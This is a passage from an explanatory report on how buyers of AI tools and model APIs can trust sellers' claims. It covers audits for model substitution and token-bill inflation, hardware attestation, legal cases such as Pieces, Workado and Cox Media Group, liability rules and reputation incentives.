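In all these experiments, buyers eventually learned what they had earned. In the repeated markets they learned it after every round, so they could tell when a problem had gone unsolved and buy less often. Users can similarly notice when a coding agent leaves a program broken, but not when a weather tool secretly stores their queries, because the forecast is just as good.

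In the 2011 experiment, overcharging is the closest match for the weather tool. A buyer whose problem was solved but who got a high bill couldn't tell whether the problem had been hard or the seller had lied. Where the rules allowed overcharging, sellers did it in 62% to 88% of the cases in which they had the chance. Liability guaranteed buyers a working service, but without verifiability sellers still overcharged in 66% to 75% of such cases, and most buyers kept trading.

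## Verification: testing tools and served models

Verification helps most with claims about hidden properties, such as a weather tool's claim to keep no record of a traveller's queries, because a reliable inspection of the tool would show whether the claim is true. In the 2011 experiment, by contrast, the student sellers kept cheating even when buyers could see which service they got. How much verification can reveal depends largely on where the software runs.

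### Reading and running a tool's code

When a tool runs on the user's own computer, an inspector can read its code and see whether it saves each city to a file or sends it to an analytics service. Shi and colleagues' checker showed that software can do much of this reading. A reader can still miss an effect deep in another program that the tool loads.

An inspector can also run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which files the tool touches and which connections it opens. This doesn't require the source code. If a weather tool sends queries to an analytics service, the sandbox would record a second connection, to an address unrelated to weather. But it records only what happens during the run, so an hour of test queries may miss a tool that uploads its usage history once a week.

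Neither method can inspect a remote server, which may run different code from the version its operator publishes. With a weather tool, the sandbox shows a city name going out and a forecast coming back, but not what is on the operator's disk.

A check also goes out of date when the code changes. Two common practices, signed releases and version pinning, limit this problem. In a signed release, the publisher adds a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can make, so anyone can confirm that the file came from that publisher and hasn't been altered since. With version pinning, the buyer uses only one fixed version. The buyer's software usually enforces this by storing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

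Together, these practices let a buyer run exactly the code that an inspector read. A signature alone doesn't show that the code is trustworthy, because a publisher can sign a tool that leaks data. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody has checked the new version.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) extends pinning to a whole agent. The agent carries a certificate with a hash of its complete set of tools, and any change to the set makes the certificate invalid until a person or organisation approves it again. Checking the basic version of the certificate takes 97 microseconds. The hash covers the source code of open-source tools, but only public details of closed-source tools, such as the name, version and input format. The operator of a closed-source weather tool could therefore start recording queries without changing those details, and the agent's certificate would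 remain valid.

### Comparing an API with a trusted copy

Customers of a model API can't inspect any code, but they can study the answers. Different models have different habits of wording and different favourite "random" numbers, and these habits show up statistically over many answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the hypothesis that an auditor tests. For every prompt x, the API should give each possible answer y with the same probability as the advertised model:

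P_API(y | x) = P_advertised(y | x).

A typical test has four steps:

1. Send a set of prompts to the API and collect the answers.
2. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted copy of the advertised model.
3. Calculate how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Mix the two sets at random many times and recalculate the difference. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, reject the claim that the models are the same.

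Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the auditor can run the trusted copy. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the trusted copy is the developer's official API. An auditor can therefore test a company that resells GPT-5 this way, but not OpenAI itself.

Gao and colleagues developed an early version of the test. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model) for Meta's Llama models. The result shows that the answers differed from the reference, but not why. The cause could be a different model, lower numerical precision or a software error.

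Later studies found cases that are harder to excuse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. Wang and colleagues report that 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) in that study's identity check failed. However, *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main fingerprinting method behind this figure wrongly flagged 14.6% of honest coding services. Even if all 24 endpoints had been honest, that rate would explain only three or four of the 11 failures.

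The problem extends to gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways and found undisclosed model substitutions and charges that differed from the announced prices.

Some substitute models are hard to detect from their answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized (lower-precision) version. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate when the models were entirely different.

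*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to generate many answers to the same prompt, then ranks all the answers, including the API's, by how predictable their words are to the trusted copy. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The auditor therefore rejects the provider's claim if the API's ranks over many prompts bunch together instead of spreading out evenly. In the paper's experiments, this test detected quantized models more often than Gao and colleagues' method with the same number of API requests.

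### Honest changes that look like substitution

A provider can change a model's answers without changing the model by adding a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each request), switching off extended reasoning, or altering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Few providers document all these choices, so an auditor's trusted copy of the model may have different settings from an honest provider's.

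Lu and colleagues ran six existing tests, including Gao's and Zhu's, on honest services for the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations. Each test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. When the service had reasoning switched off, three tests flagged it every time.

When Lu and colleagues compared honest services for open models with only the default configuration, quadrupling the size of the audit raised the average rate of wrongful flags from 23.7% to 37.0%. This is because answers differ between configurations, and a more powerful test is more likely to detect the difference.

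Tolerating larger differences doesn't solve this, because some permitted changes altered the coding agent's behaviour more than some real substitutions did. When the tolerance was wide enough to pass every honest configuration, the test missed all three altered versions of the model, including a 4-bit version that is cheaper to run.

*CertClaim* makes the permitted configurations part of the claim. The auditor collects reference answers in each configuration and rejects the claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. The rate of wrongful flags was consistent with the 5% target in all 18 experimental settings. When Lu and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of honest audits failed, the method still caught 97% of substitute models on average. It was weakest at detecting blends of a model with its own predecessor.

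Wang and colleagues instead look for behaviour that a system prompt rarely changes. They offer the model several tools that do the same job and record which one it picks. This method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models they tested. When honest providers added system prompts, it wrongly flagged 7% of them, compared with 67% for Gao's test and 53% for Zhu's. But in Lu and colleagues' experiments, a reimplementation of the tool-choice method flagged 20% of honest services even in their default configuration. Each group reports that its own method works best, so error rates from a rival's tests are a useful correction.

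Researchers also disagree about which changes are honest. Lu and colleagues count a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B as a substitute, while *API-TAIL* (2026), which describes another test, counts 4-bit versions as legitimate. A statistical test cannot determine what a provider promised, so the claim "We serve Qwen3.5-27B" can be checked only once somebody has written down which configurations it covers.

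Even then, a failed test doesn't identify the cause. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a hidden prompt, an added search tool or a different model can all produce a mismatch. A customer who finds a mismatch has grounds to demand an explanation, but doesn't yet have proof of fraud.

### When a provider replaces only some answers

A provider can also send most requests to the advertised model and a few to a cheaper one. If it substitutes 5% of requests at random, the chance that 60 probes include at least one substituted answer is

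1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

On average they include three. But an odd answer doesn't identify itself as a substitute's, since the genuine model sometimes gives odd answers too.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, work out how many probes this requires. Suppose an answer from the substitute looks odd with probability q, and the provider substitutes a share ε of requests. An auditor who flags the provider after a single odd answer will miss the substitution with probability of at most δ after

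m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

probes. If every substituted answer looks odd (q = 1), then 60 probes are enough for ε = 5% and δ = 5%. If only half do, the auditor needs 120.

An audit that flags a provider for a single odd answer can wrongly flag an honest one. If the genuine model gives an odd answer 1% of the time, 60 probes have about a 45% chance of including at least one. Keeping wrongful flags below 5% requires a genuine model that gives an odd answer less than about once in 1,200 probes. When the genuine and substitute models are too similar to meet that limit, the auditor has to compare averages instead, and the number of probes needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of requests that are substituted. Halving that share quadruples the number of probes.

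Zhang and colleagues use probes that ask for random numbers or strings, because models' answers to such requests have characteristic biases. In an audit of 80 probes where a different model answered 30% of requests, their test detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged endpoints serving the claimed model 1.7% of the time. The 85% applies to 218 of 272 pairs of models. In the other 54 pairs, the two models were too hard to tell apart reliably, often because they were closely related.

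The test in *API-TAIL* works on ordinary requests to open-weight models. It measures how surprising each answer is to the advertised model. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²), summed over t = 1, …, L,

where s_t is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t is the surprise the model would expect there, and σ_t² is its variance. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts the assumed temperature until they centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the endpoint if there are more of them than the permitted configurations would produce.

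An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). On 26 honest endpoints, the rate of wrongful flags was never above 6.9%. The next table shows how often such an audit detected simulated substitution for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B. The simulation used real answers from each substitute. Each cell gives the detection rates when 5%, 10% and 25% of requests went to the substitute.

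| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 9%, 33%, 73% | 19%, 69%, 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 11%, 42%, 78% | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Smaller model of the same generation | 29%, 83%, 100% | 69%, 99%, 100% |
| Model from another company (DeepSeek) | 76%, 100%, 100% | 94%, 100%, 100% |

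A cheap model from another company is therefore easy to detect even when it is substituted only rarely, but the previous release of the same model can be almost impossible to detect. A substitute that writes so much like the original may do less harm, though two models with similar wording can still differ in how often they give dangerous advice.

Sellers may also treat audits differently from ordinary customers, so a passed audit is weaker evidence than a failed one.

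### Hardware attestation and proofs of inference

A provider that wants to be believed can offer stronger evidence than its answers. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Remote attestation uses it as follows:

1. The customer or an auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old reply.
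2. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the protected area and signs it together with the random number and a new public key.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
4. The program signs each result with the matching secret key, which never leaves the protected area.

If the hash also covers the model's files, users can check the model's identity on every request without statistical tests. Attestation could also help the traveller with the remote weather tool. The operator could publish code that stores no queries and attest that the server runs that exact code. Somebody would still have to read the code, and everyone would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

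Attestation could also help buyers check whether the test results in a model card came from the version they are being served. SecureBio's first results for GPT-6.2 Astra came from an early variant that OpenAI later updated. If testers published the hash of the version they tested, and the API attested to the version it served, a buyer could compare the two.

A cryptographic proof of inference relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider computes a proof that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's request. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In 2025, Cai and colleagues judged that such proofs added substantial overhead for large models. Attestation added less overhead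 but required particular hardware.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent overhead figures, from a system that produces verifiable records of token use for billing. With signed receipts from the provider, five models ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of their normal throughput (the values above 100% are presumably measurement noise), and the extra processing took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. Cryptographic proofs were slower, taking 1.20 seconds in a test with eight calls when produced immediately. Committing to the data and leaving the proofs until an audit cut this to 8.65 milliseconds, though the provider must still produce the proofs if an audit takes place. These proofs cover limited parts of the billing calculation, so proving a large model's entire computation could require far more processing.

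Replay needs no special hardware or proofs. A verifier with access to the declared model repeats a recorded request under the same settings and checks that the output is close enough to the original. Zhou shows that if n such checks all pass, the provider's divergence from the declared model is at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted risk of error. With α = 5% and 60 checks, this is about 4.9%, which is the earlier calculation for 60 probes in reverse. Replay works best when a model gives the same output each time, and Zhou found that this consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models.

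These methods show which program or model produced a result, but not that the result is accurate or the program safe. An attested model can still recommend a wrong drug dose. If a tool's code uploads private files, attestation confirms only that the server runs that code. Attestation and proofs also require the provider's cooperation, as Lu and colleagues note.

### Auditing the token bill

Part of a token bill is easy to check. Lin and colleagues count the tokens in a request and its answer themselves and apply the published prices:

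expected cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price.

Cached tokens are parts of the input the provider has already processed and usually charges less for. A customer can repeat this calculation for any text they can see.

One remaining problem is that a provider can report a different split of the same words into tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* deals with this by estimating how many tokens the model would use, on average, to produce the text. Let E be the reported count minus that estimate. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and updates it after each answer:

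new score = old score × (1 + λE),

where λ determines how strongly one answer counts. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. If the provider inflates its counts, the score tends to rise until the auditor flags it.

Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, and that most major providers charge for every token but show customers only a summary. *CoIn* (2025) proposed that a trusted third party check fingerprints of the hidden text, and reported catching inflated token counts up to 94.7% of the time. But Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that an audit cannot guarantee the count if the provider supplies the evidence.

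Agents complicate verification further because one task can involve many calls that pass through several companies. Du and colleagues describe a user who authorises two calls to a model, one to draft a summary and one to check it. The agent's software might add a third call, or the gateway might bill one call twice and leave out the other. Each receipt on that bill would be genuine, so checking receipts one by one would not reveal the error.

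In one system, the user signs a spending limit and a list of permitted models before work begins. Whenever a call passes from one company to the next, both sign a record of it. The auditor then matches every call a provider accepted to exactly one receipt and recalculates the total. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills and records that carried valid signatures. The guarantee covers only calls whose records reach the auditor.

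### Who pays for the checks

The requests for a statistical audit cost little. Miao and colleagues' test takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. Collecting the trusted reference answers cost another $0.06 to $0.96, but later audits can reuse them. The larger expense is skilled work, such as finding out which settings are legitimate and ruling out innocent explanations before accusing anyone.

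That work benefits every customer, but a customer who pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose a provider overcharges 1,000 customers by $100 a year each, and a careful audit costs $5,000. Stopping the overcharging would save the customers $100,000 a year, but no single customer would spend $5,000 to save $100. Each would do better to wait for someone else to pay for the audit and publish the result.

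Some companies have more at stake. A business that sends millions of requests a day might save enough from an audit to cover the full cost itself. OpenAI may lose a sale when a reseller answers GPT-5 requests with GLM-4-9B, so it has a reason to test resellers. A gateway could check the providers it lists, but it may earn money from the sales that a bad result would stop. University researchers have done much of the public testing so far. They have good reason to publish a new method, but less reason to repeat the same audit every week. Customers would need those repeated audits to catch a provider that changes its behaviour.

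Even paying for every available check would not settle a claim about what a task needed. Attestation could confirm which model answered and an audit could confirm the token count, but neither shows how much work the task required. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a provider can lengthen a model's reasoning by adding an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can". The customer is then billed for tokens the model did generate, whether or not the task needed them. A customer can also pay for a small model and receive it when the task needed the large one. To check, the customer could run a sample of tasks on both models, or with more and less reasoning, and compare the results. A good set of tests may be enough to judge code, while other work may need an expert.

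## Liability: making false descriptions costly

Even if buyers rarely check a claim, a seller may tell the truth for fear of what happens when someone does. Suppose a false description earns the seller g. With probability p the lie comes out and costs the seller F in fines, damages and refunds. A seller who cares only about money won't lie if

pF > g.

At p = 5%, F must be more than 20 times g. A tool maker who could earn $10,000 from a false privacy promise would have to face a penalty of over $200,000.

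A liar pays a penalty only if somebody discovers the falsehood, a customer or an official acts on it, and the case succeeds. If the chances are 20%, 50% and 50%, p is 5%. False claims about hidden properties are much less likely to be discovered. If only 1% of false privacy promises are discovered, p drops to 0.25%, and the penalty for the same tool maker would have to exceed $4 million.

Few tool makers could pay that. A seller can't lose more than it owns, so raising the fine beyond that point deters nobody. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ran into this limit with Air AI, a company it accused of misleading small businesses about what they would earn from its services. The proposed settlement set a judgment of $18 million, but the operators had to pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. At p = 5%, an $18 million penalty outweighs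 any gain below $900,000, while a $50,000 penalty outweighs only gains below $2,500. The settlement also bans the operators from selling business opportunities, which may hurt them more than the payment. An anonymous developer can escape both the fine and the ban, since a court can't enforce either against someone it can't identify.

### Paying for harm and paying for falsehood

In the credence-goods model, liability means that the seller must solve the buyer's problem. Two separate legal rules partly impose this obligation. One makes sellers pay when a product injures someone, whatever they promised in its description, and the other makes them pay for a false or unsupported statement, even if it hurt nobody.

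Holding sellers liable for harm works well when their claims are about output that can visibly fail. If a medical tool recommends the wrong dose and a patient falls ill, the patient doesn't have to show that the advertised error rate was false. The seller pays for each proven injury, so it has a reason to make fewer errors. But a traveller whose queries sit in a stranger's database has no injury to report, and neither does a customer whose coding agent used ten times the necessary computation to fix a bug.

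Liability for false statements can cover the traveller's case, because the tool either stored the queries or didn't. It can also cover rate claims, if someone has enough data to test them. Need claims are harder to cover, because they are often implicit and a provider can defend them as a matter of judgement.

### An error rate of 1 in 100,000

The best-known case about a rate claim involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

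On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that the state had found these figures "likely inaccurate". The state did not give an alternative rate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its figures were right. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company also objected to the state's remarks about safety because the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates.

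No hospital could have settled the question from experience. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported Pieces' recent announcement that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those summaries would contain a severe hallucination. At ten times that rate, about 540 would, spread over many wards and several years, and staff would have to recognise each one. The count also depends on what "severe" means, and a company can lower its severe rate without improving its software by classing more of its errors as minor. Pieces used its own classification and pointed out that the industry had no common one.

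Pieces paid nothing, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). It accepted several duties for five years:

- When it advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* notes that it may instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
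- It must not mislead customers about its products' accuracy or about how it tests and monitors them.
- It must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, and which limits and misuses could harm patients.
- It must answer the state's questions about compliance within 30 days.

The agreement was an assurance of voluntary compliance. Under the Texas statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, such an assurance is not an admission of guilt, but a later breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the violation unless the company rebuts it. Customers can still sue on their own. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind the agreement on request after one year.

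As a penalty, this amounted to little beyond legal fees and bad publicity. The duty to define the metric may matter more, because a hospital that knows what counts as severe can have its own clinicians apply the same test. By the earlier 3/n calculation, though, they would still need to review about 300,000 summaries to support the advertised rate.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time.

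Unlike a hospital using Pieces, a customer could have tested this claim in an afternoon. On 20 texts of known origin, a detector that is 98% accurate should make less than one error on average, and one that is 53% accurate should make about nine. But people buy a detector for texts whose origin they don't know, so they can't tell a wrong verdict from a right one. A customer who never thought to run the test could have used the product for years without noticing how often it was wrong.

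The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no adequate evidence for it when it made the claim. On the second ground, an agency doesn't have to show that the product fails. It can ask to see the tests, and if the company has none, the claim was unlawful even if it is true. This raises p considerably for claims that buyers can't check. An investigator would struggle to prove that a remote weather tool kept a copy of a user's query, but could quickly find out whether its operator had ever tested the deletion process.

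The Commission approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado may not advertise how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It also had to email customers about the settlement. The proposed order was to last 20 years, with some exceptions, and would require the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim.

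Workado paid no monetary penalty, as Benesch points out. According to the FTC, a company that violates a final order can face a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, but that applies only after a first case has led to an order. Until then, a company like Workado mainly risks legal costs, an embarrassing email to its customers and the loss of a sales pitch.

### A hidden-property claim in court

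In May 2026, the FTC brought a case against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, over a claim that buyers could hardly have tested. The firms sold local businesses an AI-powered advertising service called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations near phones and other smart devices and targeted advertisements at people who were talking about, say, a leaking roof. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup.

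Customers couldn't tell from an email address whether it came from an overheard conversation or a broker's list. Some were sceptical and asked questions, but the answers came from the sellers. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, quotes a reply that MindSift wrote for Cox to send, which said that voice-related behaviour made up 40% to 50% of the data. The firms also promised lists of people near the customer's business, which was easier to test, and most of the people on the lists lived elsewhere.

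Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each to compensate Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) finalized the orders on 27 August. It also charged MindSift with giving Cox the means to deceive, because MindSift had written the misleading sales material. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose false tool description is copied into someone else's marketplace.

A company isn't always liable for supplying a tool that others could use to deceive. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the Commission found no allegation that Rytr itself had deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would. The Trump administration had told the FTC to drop theories of liability that burden AI innovation,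 but the agency has continued to target false claims about what a product does.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies this approach to error rates. A wrong answer from an AI system is not in itself deceptive, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that misrepresenting the likelihood of wrong answers could be. A developer would therefore not break the law just because its model sometimes invents a drug dose, but it might if the model card understated how often this happens.

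### What newer laws add

Four recent laws apply to AI developers more directly, but none of them contains a general ban on false descriptions of AI products.

| Law | What it does about false statements | What the seller may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Nothing directly, but courts consider how the seller presented the product when they decide whether it was defective | Compensation for the harm |
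| EU AI Act | Penalises makers of general-purpose models that give the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
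| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Penalises large developers for false statements in a similar field | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The EU directive covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. They can't claim for a breach of privacy alone or for purely financial loss, so the directive would help neither the traveller with the recorded queries nor the customer with the padded token bill. It also exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The EU planned a second directive that would in many cases have presumed that operators of AI systems were at fault, but withdrew it (De Chiara, Manna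 and Singh, 2026, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*).

The AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to the companies that build on those models, with exceptions for some open models. The Act's penalty for misleading information primarily protects the regulator, and a buyer benefits only if the regulator acts on what it learns.

SB 53 comes closest to covering model cards, since a claim about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon concerns catastrophic risk. Claims about drug doses or coding errors usually don't, so they are left to ordinary consumer law. The fines are also small. Under the deterrence condition with p = 5%, a $1 million penalty outweighs gains only up to $50,000. A large developer, which SB 53 defines as one with annual revenue over $500 million, could gain far more than $50,000 from a reassuring safety claim.

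### "As is"

Sellers also limit their liability by contract. The MIT License, one of the most common licences for open-source software, supplies the program "as is", without any warranty, and states that the software's authors are not liable for claims arising from its use. The seller of an MCP server can therefore promise in its description to delete every query, while using the licence to disclaim any warranty that it will. An agent choosing among tools reads the description but normally doesn't see the licence.

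Companies that rent out models use similar terms. De Chiara and colleagues note that some AI developers acknowledge that their models are imperfect and urge users to verify the output, which may waive part of the developers' legal responsibility. Commercial software contracts also commonly cap damages at the fees the customer paid over a set period, often a year. Under a one-year cap, a clinic that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, however serious the error.

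These terms mostly bind the two parties to the contract. The EU directive does not let a maker exclude its liability to injured people by contract. A disclaimer is also a weak defense against a charge of deception if customers never notice it. The FTC's proposed statement would let companies correct users' expectations through disclosure, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that they couldn't bury the disclosure in terms of service or fine print. These rules matter little in practice for hobbyists, because a regulator with a few dozen lawyers is unlikely to pursue somebody who gave away a badly described weather tool.

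### Whether the developer or the user should pay

When a hospital relies on an AI system and a patient comes to harm, the law could charge the hospital or the developer. De Chiara and colleagues model this choice. A doctor can pick a safe treatment or a risky one, which causes harm H in bad cases. Bad cases occur with probability q. The AI advises on which treatment to use. With probability a it has sound information and gives the right advice, and otherwise it hallucinates and its advice is no better than a coin toss. If the doctor follows the advice without checking it, the expected harm is

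q × (1 − a)/2 × H,

because the case must be bad, the AI must be hallucinating, and the coin must land on the risky treatment. The developer can spend money to raise a, but the doctor can't see whether it has.

If the law makes the doctor pay for harm, she checks the AI's advice whenever checking is worth the effort, and weighs the risks properly. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge extra for an improvement that no customer can observe.

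If the developer pays instead, raising a by one percentage point saves it 1% of qH/2, or 0.03 per use when q = 0.3 and H = 20. The developer improves the model until a further point would cost more than it saves. The doctor now has less reason to be careful, though she still cares about her reputation. If she catches 80% of hallucinations, the developer saves only 0.006 per point, so better human supervision can lead to a less accurate AI.

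De Chiara and colleagues find that holding the user, here a doctor, liable can be the better rule only when it leads to checks that are worth making, which happens at intermediate levels of accuracy. Once a model is accurate enough that checking it wastes time, holding the developer liable is better, because only the developer can improve it further. They also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the doctor checked. Doctors then check too much, partly to shift liability to the developer. And when the model is accurate enough that they stop checking, the developer again has no reason to invest in improving it.

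These results depend on the assumption that doctors can't observe the AI's accuracy. If they could, making them liable would be enough, since they would pay more for a more accurate AI and the developer would invest to earn the higher price. A trustworthy accuracy figure in a model card could therefore replace some of the developer's liability for harm, which is a reason to punish false figures even where hospitals already pay for mistakes. The results also depend on both sides being able to pay in full and on courts being able to trace the harm to the AI. A small developer that would go bankrupt after the first serious claim has a weaker incentive to invest in accuracy than the formula implies.

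### Warranties and insurance

A provider can also accept liability voluntarily, for example by promising customers $1,000 for every wrong drug dose. If its model makes one such error in 1,000 answers, the warranty costs it $1 per answer on average. A rival whose model errs once in 100 answers would pay $10 per answer. If customers will pay $3 more per answer for the warranty, only the accurate provider can afford to offer it, so customers can infer from the offer that the model is more accurate.

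This works only if customers notice the errors. If they discovered 1% of them, the warranty would cost the careless provider 10 cents per answer, so that provider could afford to offer the same terms. A money-back promise on a privacy claim is especially weak because customers can rarely tell when the claim is false.

Customers can't inspect a model's training data for copyrighted material, but Microsoft got around this by promising to protect paying customers if copyright owners sue them over its AI's output. Customers don't have to detect the copying, because the copyright owners do. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage people to use the software and also commit Microsoft to preventing infringement. Few other hidden properties give an outsider such a strong reason to check.

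Insurance can help when a seller is too small to pay damages. A two-person company with $50,000 in the bank can offer a hospital little compensation, but a $5 million policy makes its promise believable. The insurer also has a reason to test the product before setting a price, and the company would learn from a high premium that its product is riskier than it thought. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover on the performance of AI models since 2018.

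An insured company has less to lose from carelessness, however, unless its premium rises with the risk. Policies also generally exclude deliberate fraud, so they help more with honest mistakes than with lies. AI failures may also be hard to insure in bulk because, while car accidents happen mostly independently, a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week.

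### Whether liability makes sellers vaguer

Whether penalties push honest companies into publishing no figures, the danger already described for model cards, depends partly on how easily outsiders can check a figure. Suppose a company believes its error rate but sees a 10% chance that the figure is wrong. It faces the penalty needed to deter liars when p = 5%, which is 20 times the gain g from publishing. Its expected loss is

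0.10 × 0.05 × 20g = 0.1g,

so publishing still pays. Now suppose the company also publishes its definitions and test method, so that outsiders would catch a wrong figure 60% of the time. The expected loss rises to 1.2g, more than the gain. It would do better to call its product "highly accurate" and leave it there. A company that makes its claims easy to check is punished for doing so, unless the law treats honest error differently from lying.

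Some rules protect companies that make honest, careful mistakes. Under the Workado order, liability depends on whether the company had good evidence when it made the claim, so a claim based on a careful test that later proves wrong need not be a violation. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Such a defence reduces an honest company's expected loss towards the cost of keeping good records, while a company that invented its figure still risks a penalty.

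Vague claims also carry some risk for sellers. Sayyed (2026), commenting on the FTC's proposed statement, endorses applying deception law to express, falsifiable claims about AI, and a claim like "highly accurate" is hard to falsify. But according to Inside Privacy's summary, the FTC holds that omissions and implied claims can also mislead. Vague sellers may lose business too. In experiments by Li, Qiao and Gao, models often preferred tools whose descriptions explained their inputs and outputs, though this doesn't show that models prefer tools with published error rates.

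The Pieces agreement still allows vague advertising. The company has to define a metric only if it advertises one, so it could comply by no longer advertising a hallucination rate. Even then, it would have to tell hospitals about the known risks of relying on its summaries.

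## Reputation: ratings, repeat custom and replaceable identities

The maker of a weather tool may describe it honestly because it wants customers to return, even if a regulator would never pursue a false description. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained this incentive in 1981. A seller whose price exceeds its costs expects profits from future sales, which it loses if customers discover cheating and leave. It therefore stays honest as long as those profits are worth more than the gain from cheating.

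The provider with two models earns 1 per task if it is honest, and 4 more if it runs the small model but bills for the large one. Suppose a customer brings one task a month, and the provider values each month's income at 0.9 times that of the month before. The customer's future business is then worth

0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9,

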